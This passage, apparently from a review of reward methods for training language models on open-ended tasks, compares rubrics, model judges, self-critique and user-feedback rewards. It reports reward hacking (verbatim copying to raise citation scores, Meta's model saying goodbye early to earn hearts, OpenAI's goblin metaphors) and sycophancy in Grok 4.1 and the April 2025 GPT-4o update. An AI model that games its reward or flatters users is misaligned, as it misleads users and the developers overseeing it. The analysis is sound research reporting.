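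Reward models did better than checklists on general conversation. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with another model's answers, training with the reward model Skywork raised the win rate from 33.5% to 44.8%, while training with checklists raised it only to 36.2%. Checklists seem most useful when the customer has said clearly what the answer must contain. No people judged the trained models' answers in this study.

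Grading with checklists also took much longer than training: 92 hours on a machine with eight high-end processors, compared with about three hours. Cutting the number of scores per item from 25 to 5 reduced grading time to 40 hours but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

### Research reports

A rubric for a research report is hard to write in advance because the most useful facts may be in sources nobody has read yet. So Shao and colleagues changed the rubrics while training DR Tulu, a model that searches the web and scientific papers and then writes a report with citations.

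Before training, a language model runs a search on each question and writes a first set of criteria from the results. At every training step, it reads DR Tulu's latest answers and the sources they found, and adds criteria. Some reward useful discoveries that the existing rubric doesn't cover, and others penalise bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to improve the citation score. The training software then removes any added criterion on which all the answers got the same mark, since it can't help rank them, and keeps the ones with the widest spread of marks.

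DR Tulu averaged 65.6 on four benchmarks of long answers, compared with 50.0 for the best earlier open model and 64.9 for OpenAI's Deep Research. Rubric rewards account for only part of this result. The starting model scored 31.9 with the same search tools. Training it to imitate GPT-5's research sessions raised that to 53.9, and reinforcement learning added the remaining 11.7 points. Changing the rubrics during training, rather than keeping the first set, raised scores by up to 2 points.

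DR Tulu's lead over other open models overstates the difference. Their developers had trained them mainly to find short answers, and they gave no citations, so they scored zero for citations on one benchmark. The comparison with OpenAI's Deep Research is more relevant to customers. A query on one benchmark cost about $0.002 with DR Tulu and $1.80 with Deep Research.

People wrote or checked the criteria in all four benchmarks, and language models did the grading. Shao and colleagues also worked with medical experts on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. Systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini found more of the facts the experts had listed than DR Tulu did, but DR Tulu was competitive at supporting and combining its evidence.

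A rubric of separate facts may also teach a model to collect facts rather than interpret them. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which builds each question and its rubric from the same set of sources, compares its own model with DR Tulu on a question about companies' investments and strategies. DR Tulu listed the firms and gathered evidence on each, while DEEPRUBRIC's model began with the overall pattern and then compared the firms' roles. The paper chose this single example to illustrate its own, rival method. Still, one weakness Epoch AI found in much stronger models was trouble picking out what matters.

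### Office work

Mehta and colleagues used expert rubrics to train an agent for business tasks in CoreCraft, Surge AI's simulation of a company with customer orders, support tickets and internal tools. The rubrics test whether the agent completes tasks such as finding all of a customer's open orders. Sometimes the first search fails because a brand name is spelled differently in the system, and a good agent tries again.

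After one pass through the training tasks, GLM 4.6, an open model, completed 36.8% of new CoreCraft tasks, up from 25.4%. It also improved on three tool-use tests from other developers. Two of them were τ²-Bench Retail, which simulates customer service for a shop, where it rose from 68.7% to 76.1%, and Toolathlon, whose tasks include marking coursework and managing servers, where it rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. These tests largely check whether the agent made the right changes in the software, so an agent could not do well on them just by sounding professional.

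In a second experiment, Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts, mostly for business writing, scheduling and similar work. Each prompt had 10 to 40 criteria, and the reward was the share of them that an answer met. On new prompts, that share rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, about the same as for a model roughly 60 times larger that hadn't received this training. The model also got better at following instructions over long conversations, though all its training prompts were single messages.

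GPT-5 mini was the grader during training in both experiments, and only one training run is reported for the second. Neither experiment included a comparison model trained on the same tasks with a different reward, so the results show that training with expert rubrics works, but not that it works better than training with a cheaper rubric or a plain score. Surge AI sells expert-made data, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

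### Writing and tone

The qualities of good prose are harder to list. *Reinforcement Learning With Rubric Anchors* introduced Rubicon, a model trained with more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, language models or both. Its developers wanted it to sound less formulaic and more expressive. They wrote the rubrics first, then selected or rewrote the training data to match. After training on about 5,000 examples, the model gained 5.2 points on benchmarks of open-ended work, mostly in the humanities, and scored 2.4 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, which is more than 20 times larger.

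Those scores come from benchmarks, not readers' opinions. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) later found that Rubicon did better than the model it started from on several open-ended tests but worse on two tests of following instructions, including IFEval. That could be a bad trade-off for a customer who wants a lively press release of exactly 200 words.

RubricHub's results also suggest that creative writing improves less than other tasks. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to imitate high-scoring answers, then trained it with rubric rewards. The resulting model scored 22.6 points higher on HealthBench than the version Qwen's developers released, and 5.8 points higher on a creative writing benchmark, its smallest gain across nine benchmarks. It scored 70.4 on creative writing, against 84.0 for GPT-5.

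Some studies of writing used human judges. In *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts compared texts in pairs, and the trained models won 72.75% of the comparisons. The reward combined a judgement of writing quality with a check on whether the text followed the instructions, so the result supports mixed rewards rather than rubrics alone.

In *R2-Write* (2026), three experts reviewed the scores that language models had given to texts under a rubric, and agreed with about 90% of them. The experts saw the scores and the reasons for them before deciding, so they might have agreed less often if they had scored the texts first. Agreement on the scores also doesn't show that the rubric lists the qualities readers care about.

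### Rubrics by experts and by models

Who writes the rubrics affects how much work a developer can cover. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. Language models generated all of RubricHub's roughly 110,000 rubrics, which cover medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. At the rate Perplexity's experts drafted rubrics for DRACO, one person would have needed more than 40 years of full-time work to write RubricHub's.

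Experts take care over rubrics in ways that are difficult to automate. Surge AI's rubric writers first read several answers and restate what the user wants. If, for example, someone discusses an economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help with their Spanish, a rubric that takes the request at face value may reward a list of beginners' vocabulary.

The rubric writers also test each criterion on the grader. They mark an answer by hand and check that the grader gives the same mark. Then they edit the answer so that the correct mark changes, and check that the grader's mark changes too. In one test, the grader marked a poem containing the words "his heart" as breaking a rule against alliteration, so the writer rewrote the rule.

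A language model can write longer rubrics at little extra cost. *Rubricon* (2026, unrelated to Rubicon) counted an average of 14.7 criteria in experts' rubrics for HealthBench and between 7.9 and 24.1 in rubrics from six automatic methods. Length alone is a poor measure of quality, since a long rubric may repeat criteria or reward trivial details.

Rubrics seem to work better when their criteria fit the particular prompt. Gunjal and colleagues found that one generic list for all prompts did worse than rubrics written for each. Shao and colleagues found something similar over 500 training steps, where a general rubric barely changed the average score, from 54.7 to 54.8. Rubrics written for each question raised it to 55.6 when they came from a model's memory and to 56.7 when they were based on a web search. However, *Rubric Curriculum RL* reports better HealthBench results from comparing answers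 with each other and varying the criteria during training than from using prompt-specific rubrics.

Generated rubrics can contain serious mistakes. One science question in Gunjal and colleagues' data is about how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word is probably a garbled form of "emulsifiers", but the generated rubric gives 4 points for explaining what immulcifiers do. An answer that pointed out the error could lose those points.

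The last criterion in the rubric for the man with acidic blood describes a fault, failing to warn about the danger of correcting the acidity too fast. In training, the researchers gave such criteria a positive weight, assuming that each described avoiding a fault. A grader that took this criterion literally would reward an answer for leaving out the warning.

RubricHub's method is meant to prevent some of these errors. A language model is shown a sample answer when it writes the criteria, so that they fit the task. A model then merges the lists from several generators, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, to reduce the blind spots of any one generator. Finally, a model compares two excellent answers and adds harder criteria that could distinguish the best answers from good ones. On HealthBench, these steps together raised the trained model's score from 60.9 to 66.2.

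Li and colleagues also used newer models to write new rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions. Training on the new rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 62.1, compared with 47.7 for the originals. The use of newer models may explain much of the improvement. Even so, the 14.4-point gap between these two sets of generated rubrics was far larger than the 1.1-point advantage that Gunjal and colleagues found for generated rubrics over physicians' rubrics.

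That last result is surprising because physicians also wrote the test's criteria, which should have favoured the model trained on physicians' rubrics, but the gap is small enough to be chance. The generator had also seen reference answers. Without them, a model trained on its rubrics scored 2.8 points lower than one trained on the physicians'. A developer who replaces experts with generated rubrics may therefore still need experts, or a stronger model, to supply good answers.

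Mehta and colleagues cite clearer evidence in favour of human-written rubrics. In one study, these led to judgements about 27 points more accurate than generated rubrics did, with the same model as judge. That study measured grading rather than training, and a rubric that misjudges many individual answers can still push a model in a useful direction on average.

*RUBAS* (2026) identifies one likely source of the difference. It compared generated rubrics for the safety of AI agents with a version that people had revised. The revised version was generally stricter, which suggests that people had mainly tightened criteria that were too vague or too easy to meet. In training, an easy criterion lets the model earn reward easily.

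## Judges that score without a list of criteria for the task

Some qualities are hard to write as rubric criteria. A wedding speech can meet every criterion by thanking the hosts, telling two anecdotes and ending with a toast, yet make nobody laugh. A model judge can assess the whole speech without a rubric, using at most general instructions that stay the same for every prompt.

Some graders fall between a model judge and a rubric grader. In the implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues tested, the grader read a rubric but gave one overall mark. *UniCreative* (2026), a study of training models for creative writing, has its judge make up criteria for each request before it chooses between two texts. The important practical difference is how much of the verdict a developer can inspect. A model judge may write an explanation, but the developer can't be sure that the explanation produced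 the score.

### Scores, comparisons and rankings

The simplest judge gives each answer a single score. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, tells the judge to write out its reasoning and then give one rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The same prompt works for a eulogy and a sales email, but a 7 could mean that an answer is clear but inaccurate, or accurate but muddled.

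*UniCreative* argues that a judge's scores can also be unstable, because a mark such as 8/10 is ambiguous without something to compare it with.

A judge that gives only 0 or 1 can work well. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025), a small model trained with such a judge reached "excellence rates" of 92.4%, 96.6% and 95.0% on three measures. It generally did better than when trained with a conventional reward model, which gives finer-grained scores. One possible reason is that many of the fine differences in a reward model's scores are noise.

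A developer can also show the judge a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends this for factual tasks, where the judge may not know the subject well enough. A reference answer is less useful for a short story, because a good story may look nothing like the reference.

Comparing two answers is often easier than scoring one. Someone who can't say whether a joke deserves a 6 or a 7 can usually say which of two jokes is funnier. *UniCreative* prefers comparisons for this reason and argues that they also make it harder for a model to raise its reward by writing longer answers.

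Judges that compare answers can also be biased, for example by favouring whichever answer comes first. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a judge prompt with an instruction to avoid bias towards position and length. That judge compares the model's answer with a high-quality reference, then writes a critique for the model without revealing that a reference exists. The critique provides some of the detail that a verdict of "A is better" leaves out.

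To train with GRPO, a developer has to turn these verdicts into numbers. *ArenaRL* (2026) holds a tournament among the model's own answers to a question and ranks them, counting the best as rank 0. Each answer's reward is then:

reward = 1 − rank ÷ (number of answers − 1)

Four answers get rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and GRPO turns these into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The advantages are the same even if the four answers are nearly identical, in which case the model learns from noise.

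A judge can also read the whole group of answers at once and rank them. *EvoRS* (2026), which reviews the different kinds of judge, warns that the text may become too long for this and that the ranking can depend on which answers are in the group and the order they appear in. Rewards based on rank within a group also don't show developers whether the model is improving, because some answer always comes first.

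### A fixed set of opponents

*Tournament Style RL*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces the shifting group with a fixed set of opponents. The method is for tasks such as writing a story, telling a joke, giving supportive advice or designing a web page.

Before training, the researchers collect a small set of reference answers of varying quality and rank them. During training, the judge compares each new answer with every reference answer. The reward is the share of these comparisons that the new answer wins, which GRPO or a similar procedure can then use to update the model.

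If there are five reference answers and the model writes four new ones that beat one, two, three and four of them respectively, the rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The last two columns of the table show what happens if answer A is full of ornate metaphors and the judge always prefers them.

| Answer | References beaten | Reward | Advantage | Reward with biased judge | Advantage with biased judge |
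|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | −1.34 | 1.0 | 1.34 |
| B | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.4 | −1.34 |
| C | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.6 | −0.45 |
| D | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 1.34 | 0.8 | 0.45 |

An occasional mistake does little harm, since one wrong verdict changes a reward by only 0.2. With a single reference answer, it would flip the reward between 0 and 1. But averaging over five comparisons doesn't remove a bias that affects all five. The worst answer now has the highest advantage, so training would make ornate metaphors more common.

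*Tournament Style RL* reports clearly better results than existing methods on four subjective tasks, using two models. In blind comparisons, people also preferred the new method's outputs. The human comparisons matter because a model trained to score well with one language model may also score well with another that has similar preferences.

The choice of reference answers can determine whether this kind of training works. *Writing-RL* (2025) trains models to write long texts by comparing their answers with references. When the references were very good, the model rarely won at first, so it had few rewards to learn from and training became unstable. Weak references are also a problem, because a model that beats all of them gets the same reward for every answer. References of mixed quality should help with both problems, though a model that keeps improving will eventually need stronger ones.

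The choice of judge made less difference in that study. With Qwen-Plus as the judge, the trained model averaged 84.49 on three writing benchmarks, compared with 84.30 with DeepSeek-V3. The similar scores may mean that both judges recognise good writing, or that they make the same mistakes.

### Whether a model can recognise good writing

Some evidence favours these judges. Sawicki, Grzes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, had Claude 3 Opus rank 90 poems in small random batches. They measured each poem's quality by the kind of publication it had appeared in. The model's ranking correlated with this measure at 0.87, where 1 is the same order, compared with 0.38 for the best result from non-experts. The gap is large, although where a poem appeared is only a rough guide to its quality and the model may have seen some of the poems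 before.

Model judges are less accurate at predicting which of two stories readers will prefer. *LitBench* (2025) tests them on pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts. The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did worse than small reward models trained on 43,000 similar pairs. Training reward models to write out their reasoning before choosing made them less accurate, which suggests that step-by-step analysis may not help with judging fiction as it does with mathematics.

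Judges trained for the purpose have since improved a little. The one in *UniCreative* agreed with the labels on 80.7% of pairs in a test of creative writing, compared with 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 78% for the best conventional reward models.

People have also confirmed that comparisons can improve fiction. *Rubric Curriculum RL* uses a method somewhere between a model judge and a rubric grader. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of texts, in random order, from the model before and after this training. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. The starting model had only about 4 billion parameters, and larger models may have less to gain.

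The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models gave high ratings for literary quality to phrases that were close to gibberish. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, started with a plain text about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then made the text more and more far-fetched, adding bodily references, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate each version out of 10. One of the phrases they rated highly was "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

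Heilig tested models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and the preference remained even when they reasoned before answering. Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025, soon after GPT-5 came out. Heilig later noticed that the models had begun to call some of the test phrases a "literary experiment", and took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had taught them to recognise those phrases. If so, the fix did not work on new phrases of the same kind.

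Heilig's ratings show that a developer who used one of the tested models as a judge would reward nonsense. They don't show that OpenAI did so, although one explanation that circulated in 2025 was that it had trained GPT-5 to write what other language models rate highly rather than what readers find coherent. The models' preference for nonsense could instead have come from the text used in the first stage of their training. Heilig also worries more broadly that, because companies use models to judge other models' work, a preference like this could pass from one version to the next.

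Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, told AFP that it was unclear whether people are so different, since almost all forms of intelligence have blind spots. The Straits Times opinion piece *AI stories aren't inevitably 'not art'* gives an example from human judging. The columnist found several phrases nonsensical in a story that had won a regional award in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Some readers suspected that AI had written the story, which its author denies, but the columnist was more troubled that human judges had chosen it.

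Shevlin's comparison is partly fair, but a prize jury and a training reward are used differently. A jury reads a set of finished stories once, whereas in training the same judge scores many thousands of a model's texts and the model is updated after each batch, so training will find a weakness that a single author might never come across. Shevlin also thought the effect could make it possible to exploit processes with little human oversight, such as the use of language models to review submissions to academic journals.

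### Models that judge their own answers

A model can also judge its own work by general principles. Anthropic introduced this idea in December 2022 as Constitutional AI. It gave a model a written list of principles, with questions such as whether an answer was truthful or encouraged violence. The model criticised and revised its own answers using these principles. It also used them to choose between answers, and those choices replaced human preferences as training data. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* traces the history of Constitutional AI.

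The method was first meant to make models safer, but Anthropic later used a similar one to shape Claude's personality. For Claude 3 in 2024, the company wrote descriptions of traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Amanda Askell, who worked on this, said the model made up questions relevant to a trait, answered them, and ranked its answers by how well they expressed the trait. The process used no human data, though Anthropic said its researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

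Lambert and three co-authors published the first open version of this kind of training in 2025. They found that a trained personality held up better than one set by written instructions when users told the model to break character. Lambert also observes that such training often looks more like a way to keep users than a safety measure, and that personality is a big part of why people choose one model over another. These observations give some support to premise 5, but they are one researcher's impression of what companies do.

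AI feedback took on a larger role in training from late 2024, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) is one of the more detailed accounts of this from a developer. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on checkable tasks such as mathematics and code, and used what it calls a self-critique rubric reward for creative writing and open-ended questions.

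Before reinforcement learning begins, the team trains K2 to act as a critic, using collections of answers with known preferences. K2 then writes several answers to a prompt and, as the critic, compares them in pairs to produce a ranking, which supplies the reward.

The critic uses three sets of rules. The first covers core values for every conversation, and the second is meant to prevent reward hacking. Moonshot's staff wrote the third for particular kinds of instruction, so the system does have some task-specific criteria. The team can make some rules mandatory, but otherwise the critic sets the weight of each rule.

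This approach covers more tasks because Moonshot doesn't need a new rubric for every poem or piece of advice. The critic can weigh qualities differently for each request, but nobody sets those weights or can easily find out what they were. An answer might win because it was warm, thorough, or written in a style that K2 already favoured. The last reason is more likely when a model judges its own answers, and Epoch AI found that much newer models also prefer their own output.

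Moonshot tries to keep the critic accurate by updating it with the results of K2's checkable tasks. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* presents this as a way to carry objective feedback over to subjective judgements. The updates may well help the critic judge facts and logic more accurately, but they seem less likely to help it judge whether a joke has gone on too long.

The team evidently regarded exploitation as a real risk, since it wrote a set of rules against it. It also added a separate check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), which describes K2's successor, emphasises joint training on text and images and a system that divides a task among agents working in parallel. This leaves open whether the self-critique reward has changed.

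### Grok 4.1

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company used advanced reasoning models as reward models to improve Grok's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, qualities it says no program can verify. It doesn't describe the instructions it gave these judges.

For two weeks before releasing Grok 4.1, xAI ran blind comparisons between preliminary versions of it and the previous model in real conversations. Users preferred the new versions 64.78% of the time, though the figure may not apply exactly to the released model. Grok 4.1 also ranked first on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes. Its high score on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, is weaker evidence that users like the model, because another language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, marks the test.

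Over the same period, the model became more likely to agree with users who were wrong. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes a sycophancy test in which the user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. In one example, the user asks which element sodium bicarbonate contains besides sodium, carbon and oxygen, and guesses nitrogen. Grok 4 had a sycophancy rate of 0.07. Grok 4.1's rate was 0.19 when it reasoned before answering and 0.23 when it did not. On a separate test of whether a model lies under pressure, the rate rose from 0.43 to 0.49 with reasoning and 0.46 without.

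The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggests that the push for emotional intelligence may have made the model more eager to please. This is plausible because a judge that looks for warmth may prefer an answer that gently agrees with the user over one that corrects them, and the model could learn to do the same on questions of fact.

But the timing doesn't prove that the model judges were responsible. After the first stages of training, xAI used example answers, human feedback, verifiable rewards and model-based graders, and a change in any of these could have affected sycophancy. People like to hear that they are right, so the human feedback alone might have made the model more sycophantic. xAI also trained the model specifically to be less sycophantic and says that this worked, but the final rate was more than double Grok 4's. Outsiders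 can't separate these influences without a version of Grok 4.1 that lacks only the style reward.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) comes closer to identifying a cause. It describes the company's investigation into why its models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

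The company found that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic. This setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained only part of this, so OpenAI examined the rewards. It compared answers to the same training tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers that used either word. The percentage doesn't measure how much higher the reward was.

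OpenAI does not say whether that reward came from a model judge, a rubric grader or something else, so the case is evidence about rewards for style in general. The reward was meant to encourage playfulness, and the model learned that mentioning goblins was an easy way to get it.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without them. The company thinks reused answers made this worse. After some answers containing goblins were rewarded, the model produced more such answers, and some of its answers became examples for later training. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

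OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and it mentioned goblins even more often, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added a written instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions.

Users and a safety researcher alerted OpenAI to the problem, which had not shown up as a falling test score. The users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the researcher, who had noticed a few mentions of goblins, asked for a check on the word. Most habits that a style reward can teach are less conspicuous. Flattery is one of them, and Lambert recounts that OpenAI's tests also missed it in the GPT-4o update the company withdrew in April 2025.

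## User ratings and user behaviour as a reward

Any customer can react to any answer, so user ratings give a developer very broad coverage. They also come from the people the work is for, whereas a rubric or a model judge only estimates what those people want. But people can like an answer that doesn't help them.

### What each signal measures

A stated rating, such as a thumbs up, records whether the user approved of an answer when they read it. Inferred satisfaction is a guess based on behaviour, such as whether the user copied the answer, kept a code edit or complained in the next message. A later outcome, such as whether the user passed the exam they were revising for, is the closest of the three to a measure of benefit, but it may not be known for months.

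Users rarely give explicit ratings. Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about 0.1% of its messages, according to Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Most answers get no reaction, and a missing reaction is hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a user copies an answer only if they like it and bother to act. Suppose users like 600 of 1,000 answers but copy only 30 of those, or 5%. Of the 970 answers they didn't copy, they liked 570, so a reward that treated every uncopied answer as a failure would be wrong about 59% of them.

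A written complaint carries more information than a thumbs down, which applies to the whole reply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I said YES or NO only" after a long reply. The method shows this message to the model and recalculates how probable each token of the original reply would have been if the model had known about the complaint. If a token's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1, its training signal is the natural logarithm of 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or about −1.39, and the model becomes less likely to write it. Because each token gets its own signal, the method can identify the part of the reply that went wrong. It depends on the complaint being fair, because the model could also learn to give in to a user who insists on a false belief.

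### Advice the user does not want to hear

Suppose a user plans to put their savings into a friend's restaurant and asks for help with the business plan. The figures show that the takings won't cover the rent, so the correct advice is not to invest. The table shows how the user might respond to two answers.

| Signal | Answer that advises against investing | Answer that praises the plan |
|---|---|---|
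| Rating | Thumbs down, or none | Thumbs up |
| Next message | An argument | Thanks, and a request for next steps |
| Savings two years later | Probably intact | Possibly gone |

Only what happens to the user's savings would show that the correct advice was better, and by the time that is known, the developer has long since replaced the model. Even that evidence is incomplete, because a user who decides not to invest in the restaurant never learns what would have happened to the money.

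An experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) supports the guesses in the first row. In the experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or did not. Those who got the affirming version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

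The study measured what people intended to do, so it can't show whether any friendships suffered, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. But the chatbots people already use also tend to take the user's side. In the version that *Science* published in 2026, Cheng and colleagues report that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the writers of Reddit posts about half the time when the forum's readers had judged those writers to be in the wrong.

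### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, is the clearest documented case of a company deciding a release based on user approval. The main source is OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of rewards, which reflect such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, the company added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

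This can happen even when the primary reward has no fault. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.3 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer scores higher, 0.8 to 0.6, if only the primary reward counts. Making the thumbs reward 30% of the total puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.69 to 0.65.

OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs before any user sees a model, generally looked good. The company then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on randomly chosen groups, and those users seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that these users were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day.

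Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

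OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to launch the update on the strength of good metrics, despite a few people's doubts. It launched "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called that decision wrong.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. Many immediately complained about the flattery, and the chatbot told one user, who was mocking it, that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. The company responded on Sunday night by changing the model's written instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

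The version OpenAI restored was also somewhat sycophantic. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version, from March. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its fuller account, the company announced changes to its release process. It added tests for sycophancy, planned trials with volunteers before some launches, and promised to block a release over behaviour or personality problems even when A/B tests look good. Neither statement rules out using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward, and OpenAI still describes the data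 as often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI says GPT-5, released in August 2025, cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds. The article also reports at least 13 lawsuits over harm that GPT-4o allegedly caused. The lawsuits concern GPT-4o in general, which was in use long before and after the four days of the April update.

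Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had also counted users' daily return in favour of the April update, so it was still trying to increase a measure that flattery can raise.

It remains unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs reward. In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its teams traced it to giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked. Separating these causes would require comparing models that differ only in how much weight their training gave to user approval.

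### Training on hearts

Meta ran that kind of experiment. Han and colleagues trained a small model on a million examples from the company's chatbot to predict whether a message would get a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to keep using the chatbot. When the share of first-day messages that a new user gave a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs up, the same difference went with 5% higher odds.

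Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that real users gave. Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but gave the predicted heart a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
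|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,100 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score is also an estimate, because it comes from a reward model trained on expert annotators' preferences. The 9.7% gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%. Even so, as the weight on approval rose, users gave more hearts and the answers became less helpful by the annotators' standard.

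The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say goodbye sooner. When one user typed gibberish, the version that put the most weight on hearts said goodbye on every turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts.

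Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a valid one, so the predictor also tended to give low scores to valid refusals. Filtering such cases out of its training data made little difference, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. They suggest that a future version could count the predicted heart only when the helpfulness score is high, which would let the model say goodbye when the user expects it.

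Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a cheerful tone may be much of what users want, so the reward may have partly worked for them. It worked poorly when the model needed to ask the user another question before it could help.

*CharacterFlywheel*, a later paper by a second Meta team (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team aimed to increase engagement, meaning how many people chat and how much, and seven of the eight versions they tested after launch did so. Yet they concluded that predictions of user reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward.

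They had found several ways for a model to exploit such predictions. Users often saved their thumbs up for the final answer instead of giving it to an early clarifying question, so the predictor scored long answers higher than questions. Many gave it at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. The share of positive reactions also differed between, say, romantic role-play and image requests, so the predictor could predict well by recognising the type of conversation without judging the answer. A user's good mood from an earlier message could also raise the score.

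Version 12's win rate according to the team's reward model rose to 70.7%, but engagement fell when real users tried it. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model has learned to get high scores rather than engage users. They use predicted reactions only as extra scores when choosing which of several answers to keep as training examples. They had these problems even though their goal was engagement, which is much easier to measure than whether the conversations benefited people.

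### Cursor's real-time training

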